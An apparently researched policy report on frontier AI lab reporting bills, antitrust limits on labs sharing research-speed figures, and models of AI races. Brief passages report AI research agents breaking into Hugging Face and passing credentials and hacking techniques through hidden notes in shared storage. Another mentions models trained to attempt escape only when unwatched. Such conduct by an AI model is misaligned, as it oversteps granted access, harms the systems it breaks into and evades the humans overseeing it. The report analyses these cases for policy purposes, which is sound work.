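The broader of two current bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. A large developer would have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as in California, and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports too, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER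 Act Section by Section* (2026).

The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count even if nobody was hurt. An event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, although the bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control". A rapid but orderly speed-up in research still would not count as an incident.

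The number of reports could also mislead. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that reports of escape attempts would fall whether a lab trained its models not to want to escape or accidentally trained them to try only when nobody is watching.

The bill would let the government act on some of this information. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model. A rival lab that received the same report could slow only its own work. But the government would need evidence of catastrophic risk to issue such an order, and a figure for research speed would not be enough on its own.

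The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. The official in charge could raise the threshold as ordinary models get bigger, but could not lower it if algorithms improve.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in June, would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover. It could do so by capability, so that a lab could not escape the duty just by training a model more efficiently.

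Two conditions narrow the duty. First, the developer must know, or reasonably believe, that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A lab that sincerely expected a speed-up to be harmless might not have to report it, while a more worried lab with the same evidence would. Second, the word "unprompted" could exclude even more. Lab agents usually do research because someone has asked them to, so a company might use agents to double its pace and argue that none of them had acted unprompted. The Commerce Department could define the term in its guidelines, but on the plainest reading, the bill covers a model that starts doing AI research on its own initiative better than it covers the way labs use AI.

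Moran's bill gives labs some reason to be candid. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court. Governments could use it to regulate the developer only to address a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Commerce would share them with other agencies where appropriate and tell congressional leaders about them, within 48 hours in the most urgent cases, but the bill does not list competitors as recipients.

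In early September, neither bill was close to passing, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lehane urged Congress that month to act before it adjourned. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Rule | Status | What it covers inside a lab | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
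| SB 53 (California) | In force | Summaries of catastrophic risk every three months; narrowly defined incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same summaries; the same incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incidents, with doubt about unreleased models | AI Office |
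| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Voluntary | Security flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | Other members |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Periodic summaries of catastrophic risk; more broadly defined incidents within 72 hours | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | A model's "unprompted" ability to speed up AI research, within seven days | Commerce Department; congressional leaders |

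### Compulsory measurement or voluntary publication

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would go further than either bill in measuring automated research. Congress would require developers above certain capability thresholds to undergo regular assessments by independent organisations. Early priorities would include highly capable models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also says labs should publish how they track this progress and share "appropriate" measurements of it with CAISI, which would develop the measurement methods. CAISI would pass its conclusions to policymakers and national security agencies.

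OpenAI gives several reasons for sending the measurements to a government body. It thinks no single company should decide how fast AI advances, and that elected governments currently know too little about what happens inside labs to decide either. It says testing models just before release is too late to show how capabilities are changing internally. It also warns that competitive pressure among developers could intensify without shared measurements. That last reason would also support telling rivals something, since a lab that overestimates its competitors may race harder than it needs to. But the blueprint lets CAISI decide what to do with the figures and doesn't propose that it share them with other labs.

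*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the central duty in OpenAI's June blueprint cannot yet bind anyone because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI itself has used the term inconsistently. The blueprint defined it as AI accelerating AI development and saw "early signs" of it. In September, Lehane wrote that agents doing several days of a researcher's work showed where AI development was heading but were not recursive self-improvement. A lab would already have something to report under the June definition but might have nothing to report under the September one.

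A law could avoid part of this difficulty by specifying which figures labs must report. Labs can measure how much computing power their agents use, or how their models score on a fixed set of tests, without agreeing on when self-improvement begins. Officials would still have to interpret the figures, but they could start collecting them before the definition is settled.

Khan's objection to the public part of the blueprint is harder to answer. A lab would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to redact, on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan suggests a fixed list of contents, a schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and an unredacted copy for the regulator. Reports that could be compared across labs would also let competitors examine how a lab had tested its models.

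OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state duties would disappear with no working replacement. Labs would then have to report less about internal models than California requires now.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' August report, prefers publication to confidential reporting. It recommends that labs publish data on their models' general capabilities, how well the models perform AI research tasks, and how the labs are automating their own work. The data on automation would include the gap between internal and released models, how often people step in, and how computing power is divided among training, experiments and customers. Fist and colleagues found almost no legal requirement to publish any of this.

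They think the commercial risks are manageable. Most frontier labs, in China as well as the United States, probably know the general technical facts already, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. Data on particular companies is more sensitive, but they argue that the public interest in it outweighs the risk. They would make an exception for some breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign labs have not made.

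Even so, Fist and colleagues would not require labs to publish these data. They want employees and industry bodies to press for publication, and would legally require labs to publish only information more closely related to safety, such as how a lab manages risk and how it intends its models to behave. They would also have labs report incidents to the government. They don't argue separately against a wider mandate, but it would fit poorly with two of their general tests for policy: a measure should have few downsides if the danger proves small, and it should not create regulatory powers that someone could misuse.

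Voluntary publication does badly on another of their tests, which is that policy should not disadvantage more cautious labs. A lab that publishes how it divides its computing power helps every competitor and gets nothing in return from those that stay silent. The labs whose figures would be most alarming also have the most reason to opt out. A legal duty would remove the disadvantage of publishing among the companies it covered, though foreign labs could still read whatever American ones had to publish.

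OpenAI's approach would require labs to report information but keep most of it from rivals, while the Institute for Progress would let rivals see the information but make reporting voluntary. Neither gives labs a way to confidentially exchange figures that are too sensitive to publish. The blueprint asks policymakers for "legal certainty" so that labs can collaborate on safety, including by sharing evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Labs would need that certainty even more if they wanted to compare the pace of their research, because those figures bear directly on how they compete.

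## Does competition law let rival labs exchange this information?

Labs can safely publish how fast their own research went last year. Privately swapping current figures would be riskier, and a swap that supported an agreement to slow down would probably be illegal in the United States and the European Union. No court has ruled on such an exchange between AI labs, so these judgements rest on cases from other industries.

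### What makes an exchange illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on collusion, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", so a lab that acts alone can't break it. Courts apply one of two tests to an agreement. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal "per se", meaning the court won't consider any justification. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

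Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even an exchange of prices between competitors is not illegal per se. But if companies exchange figures to carry out an agreement to limit output, the exchange helps to prove the agreement, and a court can treat that agreement as illegal per se.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a similar distinction. Regulators need not prove that an agreement had any effect if it restricts competition by "object", but for all other agreements they must show a restrictive effect. Companies can defend either kind by proving that consumers share in the benefits, though this is hard for restrictions by object.

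EU law is stricter about information in one respect, because it presumes that a company that learns a rival's plans and stays in the market will use what it learned. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that this presumption can apply after a single meeting. An exchange of information can also break the law even if it doesn't support a wider agreement. In 1998 the same court upheld a ban on an exchange of sales figures among tractor makers in Britain, although the figures did not include prices.

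Four features make an exchange riskier. An American appeals court considered all of them in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data. Current or future figures are riskier than old ones, because they help a company predict what its rivals will do next. Figures for named firms are riskier than averages. A private exchange is riskier than publication, because publication also helps customers. An exchange is also riskier in a market with few firms, because they can coordinate more easily.

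US antitrust agencies used to say they would normally not challenge an information exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. The agencies wrote this guidance for health care, but other industries relied on it too. They withdrew it in 2023, so it no longer protects anyone, but it gives a rough idea of what regulators once considered harmless.

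### A lab publishes a yearly figure

A lab runs little legal risk in either jurisdiction if it announces every January how much faster its research went in the previous year. The risk is low because the lab decided to do so alone, the figure is old, and anyone can read it.

The risk grows if the lab also announces its plans, especially if they depend on what its rivals do. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, with inviting a competitor to collude. Its chief executive had explained on a call with analysts how Valassis would price its inserts depending on what the competitor did. A lab that promises to slow down if others do makes a similarly conditional offer, though for a very different reason.

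A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 may test how far labs can coordinate in public. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four paying AI subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make their subscriptions worth less. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of coordination.

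The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They will have to prove that the companies agreed with one another, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough. Public replies supporting a rival's proposal go somewhat beyond parallel behaviour, but the companies could have made them without promising anything specific.

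### Four labs compare their speed every month

Suppose four labs privately tell one another each month how fast their research is going. This exchange has all four risk features, and the arrangement to share figures is itself an agreement. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would still have to show that the agreement harmed competition.

A lab that doesn't know how fast its rivals are progressing has to keep improving its models in case they are about to overtake it. If it learned that all of them were slow, it could compete less hard by postponing its next model or raising its prices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that sharing sensitive material such as planned release dates could weaken competition even without a formal agreement. Research speed reveals less than a release date, but a rival that knows a lab's pace and when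 it released its last model can better predict when it will release the next.

The labs might reply that the exchange keeps them from racing harder than they need to. A safety advocate would see that as the main benefit, but an antitrust lawyer could call it the harm, since less pressure to race means less competition. The labs would do better to argue that the figures help them make safer products that customers want, and to show that this requires monthly figures for named labs.

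The labs could reduce the risk by sending their figures to an intermediary that returned only an average, but an average of four figures conceals little. Suppose the labs are moving at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9 times their old pace, an average of 1.3. The slowest lab can multiply the average by four and subtract its own figure, which leaves 4.2 for the other three. If two of those have published their figures, it can work out that the last is at 1.9. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted "at least five frontier AI labs". If there are only five, all would have to take part to meet even the agencies' old minimum.

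In Europe, the tractor case suggests that regulators could challenge such an exchange even if it covered only past progress. If the labs also discussed their plans, regulators could more easily treat the exchange as a restriction by object.

### The labs also agree to slow down

The legal risk is greatest when labs use the figures to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a closely related arrangement, the coordinated pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other labs would then be notified and stop work on similar models until the first lab had dealt with the danger.

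The antitrust risk depends on how the labs commit to pausing. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the labs sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. The labs could instead each sign separately with the same auditor, who would tell the others to pause if one lab's model fails a test. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. A law requiring the pause would remove the risk.

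A pause is more likely to hold if labs make firm commitments, notify one another and check compliance, but these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Exchanging figures on research speed would have both effects.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's principle that competition serves the public best. Courts may be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. But a lab that relied on either argument would risk years of litigation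 and damages equal to three times the harm.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices. Labs that agreed to hold back a technology would say they were preventing a disaster, whereas the carmakers were withholding a benefit to public health, but both agreements would limit how good the companies' products could be.

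### Is the law stopping labs, or their fear of it?

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation short of a pause would survive in court. In the 2025 paper, he writes that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models may not raise serious concerns. Legal uncertainty is the larger problem, because a company's lawyers may advise against cooperation that a court would eventually allow. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests this uncertainty may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

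Others worry more about the law itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* accepts that labs can presumably share some information about security risks, but warns that public-safety arguments are weak even under the rule of reason. It also gives the clearest example of labs failing to cooperate. Chinese labs have been training models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and American labs all want to stop it. But Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

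In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. The labs also disagree with each other. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman replied that OpenAI did not think labs had to wait for an exemption to begin.

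Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different kinds of cooperation. The legal risk is fairly low for a warning about a security flaw, high for a pact to slow down, and somewhere in between for a monthly exchange of data on research speed. Because that data is about how labs compete, sharing it is riskier than sharing most safety information. Labs may also overstate the legal risk, because they have commercial reasons to keep their pace secret.

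### Guidance, letters and exemptions

The quickest remedy would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain what they will tolerate. They published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines protected some research collaborations if at least three independent rival efforts remained. With five frontier labs, a project involving four of them would leave only one rival, too few to meet that condition. In 2026 the agencies asked the public about replacing the guidelines, and several groups, including the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked for clearer rules on safety testing or information sharing.

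A lab could also describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them worse off. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security warning but acceptable for a regular exchange of figures.

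Neither guidance nor a letter would stop customers or state governments from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers more protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages if they lose. The act covers the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", so labs might be able to set up their exchange as a joint research project on how AI changes the pace of research. They would need a contract. The act would still not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution.

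Congress could go further and grant an exemption, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced it as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its sponsors include Obernolte, Trahan and Moran, who also proposed the two bills on reporting to government.

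The bill would protect exchanges of information about six kinds of risk, and coordinated delays in developing or releasing a model. One of the six is the "autonomous improvement of AI", but only if it poses another listed risk, such as help with weapons or a substantial loss of human oversight. So if a lab doubled its pace of research while people still directed the work, the bill would not clearly protect an exchange about that speedup. Labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay.

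By mid-November Congress had not passed the exemption, and the agencies did not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety. Officials had become openly hostile to the exemption. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that a month later the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

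### Could an exemption shelter collusion?

Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

Concerns about such exchanges have some historical basis. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of using a joint pollution-control programme, begun in the 1950s, to delay the equipment it was supposed to develop. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An outsider would have had trouble telling slow research from deliberate delay, and would have the same trouble with AI labs that claimed to be slowing down for safety.

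An exemption could also entrench the largest labs. If they agreed to limit how fast their models improved, each could keep its customers while spending less to stay ahead. If they exchanged research figures only among themselves, start-ups would have to plan with less information. The bill would also protect smaller developers, but it would not oblige the large labs to include them.

The bill's safeguards partly address this concern. Price-fixing would remain illegal, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) emphasises that companies would bear the burden of proof. But it also lists Google among the bill's supporters, and a company's good faith is hard to judge when slowing down would both reduce danger and save the company money.

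Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to limit competition, they would soon have to consider every other social goal. One expert preferred rules that bind labs in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to make frontier models safe.

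### What changes if the law requires disclosure

A company that discloses its research speed because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone, so a federal duty would protect labs more reliably than guidance, as long as they shared only what the statute required. If their executives met afterwards to discuss what to do about the figures, section 1 would apply to that discussion. A state could impose a duty too, but to be sure of protecting an exchange between competitors, it would have to make clear that it meant to displace competition and actively supervise the labs' conduct.

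A duty to disclose might also help in Europe, where an American exemption would not. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters argued that a US exemption should protect them from EU law. The Court of Justice disagreed, because US law allowed their cartel but did not require it. Labs would have a better argument if US law required them to disclose, and they would be safer still if the EU imposed the same duty.

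Compulsory disclosure can still weaken competition. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, and concluded that publication had probably made it easier for firms to avoid undercutting one another. Labs could similarly use figures on research speed to see when they could compete less hard without falling behind. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring only older or combined figures, but these would be less useful to a lab deciding whether to slow down now.

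## Would sharing with rivals slow the race or speed it up?

When Denmark's concrete makers could see one another's prices, they competed less. If AI labs reacted the same way to figures on one another's research speed, the race between them would slow, as many of their own employees want. But a lab that learns a rival has sped up may speed up too. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, and the answer depends largely on whether labs are able and willing to slow down at all.

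### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that information makes a race more dangerous. It models teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

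A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 2, the leading lab's capability is 1.6 and the follower's is 1.2. If each lab knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its precautions at half its capability. The leader chooses 0.8, wins, and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If the labs know each other's capabilities, the leader sees that the follower could reach a score of 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader cuts its own precautions to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60%.

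The same knowledge can make a race safer when it isn't close. If the leader's capability were 1.8 and the follower's 0.4, a leader who knew this could take full precautions and still win. The risk would be zero, compared with 10% if the leader did not know how far behind the follower was.

With these values of e and µ, disclosure makes the race safer whenever the follower has less than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time. But it still raises the average risk from 33% to 42%, because the leader may give up nearly all its precautions when the gap is narrow and can't take more than full precautions when the gap is very wide. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe the same two opposing effects among states racing to build a dangerous military technology.

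The average risk also depends on the number of labs, their enmity and how much capability matters. The figures below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | No lab knows any capability, even its own | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two labs, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five labs, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

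Labs today measure their own progress, so the last two columns apply. Disclosure lowers the risk in the second row, where the labs are less hostile and skimping on precautions matters more than ability. With five labs, roughly the number at the frontier, disclosure makes almost no difference, because each lab expects someone to be close behind and cuts its precautions anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out much of what real labs could do. Each team makes a single choice, and none can stop, slow down or reach an agreement. Capabilities are also fixed, so a lab that finds it is behind can cut corners on safety but can't put more chips and people into research.

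### When labs are able to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing. While either firm keeps advancing, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once this risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does. If both are rational and each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow.

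Delays in sharing news can undo this. A firm that stops first falls behind its rival until the rival learns that it has stopped. If that takes too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by supposing that each firm thinks the other might never stop, whatever it learns. Faster news now reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because a trustworthy rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, a plan to stop together fails.

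In one of their examples, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, and a race would end in disaster after a year on average. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop at once, though they may also race forever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a modest gain in transparency could do harm even when a larger one would do good.

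Anthropic's Jack Clark read Fudenberg and Koh's paper as support for arms-control methods, concluding in *Import AI 468* that labs will need ways to share information about the state of their development and tools to verify it. That fits the cases in which firms largely trust each other. Where they trust each other less, the paper's results also give a reason to be wary of partial measures.

### What labs assume about silent rivals

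Secrecy can also speed up a race, as OpenAI warned in its June blueprint. Suppose a lab thinks a rival might be moving at one to three times its old pace. If the lab plans for the worst, it will race as if the rival's pace had tripled, although the rival may not have sped up. A reliable figure for the rival's pace would remove the part of the pressure that comes from fear.

The argument depends on labs planning for the worst case. A lab that plans for the average case instead starts from an estimate of twice the old pace. The true pace would be above that estimate about as often as below it, so disclosure would make some labs hurry and let others relax.

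Some evidence suggests that labs respond to rumours. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of launching a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The other party's silence did not keep OpenAI from reacting, though a confirmed report might have prompted the same reaction.

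Better information doesn't always slow a race that began out of fear. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, a US National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### A bare warning

The least a lab could tell its rivals is that it has crossed a threshold, without figures or details. Rivals would still learn that the threshold can be crossed.

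Ding models a similar warning, in which a lab finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and can publish it so that others can prepare defences. But advanced labs find such dangers more often, so a rival takes the warning as a sign that the lab may be ahead. For example, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and gave selected defenders access to help fix them. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to AI for cybersecurity. Ding notes that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

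In Ding's numerical example, there is a 70% chance that a lab with such evidence is advanced. The rival finds it worthwhile to speed up if it thinks this chance is at least 60%. Advanced labs have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they report only 18% of their dangerous findings, while other labs report 28%. A warning therefore implies only a 60% chance that the lab is advanced, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

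Better defences reduce the chance of an accident by three percentage points, while a rival that speeds up adds four. Warnings therefore make the world safer in this example as long as fewer than three-quarters of them lead the rival to speed up. If the law forced every lab to publish its findings, a warning would again imply a 70% chance that the lab was advanced, and the rival would speed up every time. Each warning would then raise the chance of an accident by a net one percentage point. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, but the example gives a reason to think that compulsory public warnings could do more harm than voluntary ones.

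A confidential channel to defenders works better than public warnings alone. When Ding lets labs choose between warning the public and warning defenders in private, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Because advanced labs now have another way to report, even a small chance of pursuit leads some of them to use the confidential channel. Labs of both kinds also report more of their findings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. This favours warning a government body or other defenders over warning rivals.

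A warning that research had sped up would probably provoke rivals more than the warnings in Ding's example, because it would be direct news of progress. But Ding notes that the news would discourage rivals from investing if the lead were so large that they thought they couldn't catch up.

### Agreed measurements

Labs could instead agree on a way to measure their pace and share the measurements with each other. This would be most useful if they had already agreed to limit that pace.

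*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid it by moving only as fast as safety research does. But a firm that can hide its models until release can race in secret. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months. A firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. Sharing figures monthly would reduce that lead to about two weeks.

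Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators like METR who work inside the company. But this helps only when the danger to the firms' own profits is moderate. If the danger is low, they race even when they can see all of each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even when they see that progress only after long delays. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and labs that also worried about harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

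Sharing information doesn't guarantee that labs will slow down. However short the delay in sharing, both labs may still race, because neither gains by slowing down alone against a rival that will race regardless. Without an agreement, each lab could simply use the shared figures to see whether it is winning.

The effect also depends on whether the shared figures describe a lab's pace or its position. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the leader cuts precautions because it sees that the follower is close. A figure for pace doesn't directly show how close a lab is, though rivals could use it to update their estimate of its position from its last release.

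### Safety findings from automated research

Labs could also tell one another what they learn about the dangers of automated research, such as how agents misbehave and which safeguards catch them. At the Black Hat security conference, for example, OpenAI explained how the agents that broke into Hugging Face had started their message board. According to Clark, one agent discovered it could write files to Artifactory, a system for storing software, and left a note there for another agent. Agents were soon using these notes to share login credentials and hacking techniques. A rival that runs thousands of agents can now check its own shared storage for such messages, but the disclosure doesn't help it train a better model.

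Outsiders seldom see such details. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member explains why, using the group's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show that each question it asked the labs was clearly connected to that risk, so it couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the answers. When more of their peers were able to join the discussion, the newcomers raised many points that the small group had missed.

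In the same essay, the METR staff member argues that researchers at competing labs may be the best people to spot dangerous practices, because they have the expertise and a reason to speak up. They may also have made the same mistakes. Several labs have reported accidentally training their models on their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Labs try to avoid putting much training pressure on this reasoning so that they can monitor it. A lab that explained how the accident happened could help others avoid it.

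Sharing safety findings should make labs more willing to slow down. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth when they slow to its pace. In the version with a constant risk, the level of danger needed to sustain a safe pace halves when safety research speeds up from half to three-quarters of the firms' top speed. A race is still possible even when safety research is very fast.

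Some safety findings would also speed up research. Training models on human feedback began partly as work on safety and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Similarly, a lab that learned a better way to supervise agents could safely hand them more of its work.

### Access to the internal model

A 2026 proposal called "internal model transparency" would let rivals use a lab's best research tool. Once a lab deployed a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other labs use it too. The rivals would not get the model's weights, training data or training method.

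The proposal aims to make automated research less useful for beating competitors. Suppose Google DeepMind has the best model for science and Anthropic the best one for coding. At present, Anthropic could use its coding model to build a science model that beats Google DeepMind's. Under the proposal, Google DeepMind could use Anthropic's coding model too. It could combine that model with its own scientific data, which it would not have to share, and stay ahead in science.

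Each lab would then prefer to let another lab pay for the next coding model. Suppose a better model would cost a lab $2 billion and give it a $3 billion advantage if nobody else could use it. If rivals also had it, the advantage might shrink to $1 billion, and the lab would do better to spend the money on data. The proposal's author expects labs to invest less in automating research for this reason. Progress would slow, and no regulator would have to set a speed limit or judge whether any model was safe.

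The author also thinks sharing would make it harder for one company to keep the most powerful model to itself, and would let rivals test internal models for dangers. A research-only model at OpenAI led the break-in at Hugging Face, and safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have noticed problems that OpenAI missed.

But the author admits that the proposal would probably speed up total progress at first, because it would let slower labs back into the race. Suppose the leader's internal model has doubled its pace, while four rivals have sped up by only 25%. With access to the model, the rivals might double their pace too. The leader would stop pulling away, but its rivals would be moving faster, and a slowdown is harder to coordinate among five close competitors than among one or two. Any benefit would come later, when labs chose not to build the next such model.

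Labs might build the $2 billion model anyway, because coding models earn a lot of money. If it also brought in $1.5 billion from customers, the total return would be $2.5 billion even after rivals gained access. The author concedes that the proposal would weaken only one of several motives for automating research.

A lab could also comply in name only, by serving rivals a weaker version of its model or charging them an absurdly high price. Anthropic's short-lived policy of quietly limiting Fable's help with AI research shows that a lab can weaken a model for rivals without telling them. Honest compliance would take chips away from the lab's own work. The lab would keep the weights, but rivals could train their own models on the answers they received.

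### The research methods themselves

The most far-reaching proposal would make the research itself public. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might go wrong. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group now wanted to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Plan A, the group's preferred plan, would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency" as part of that deal.

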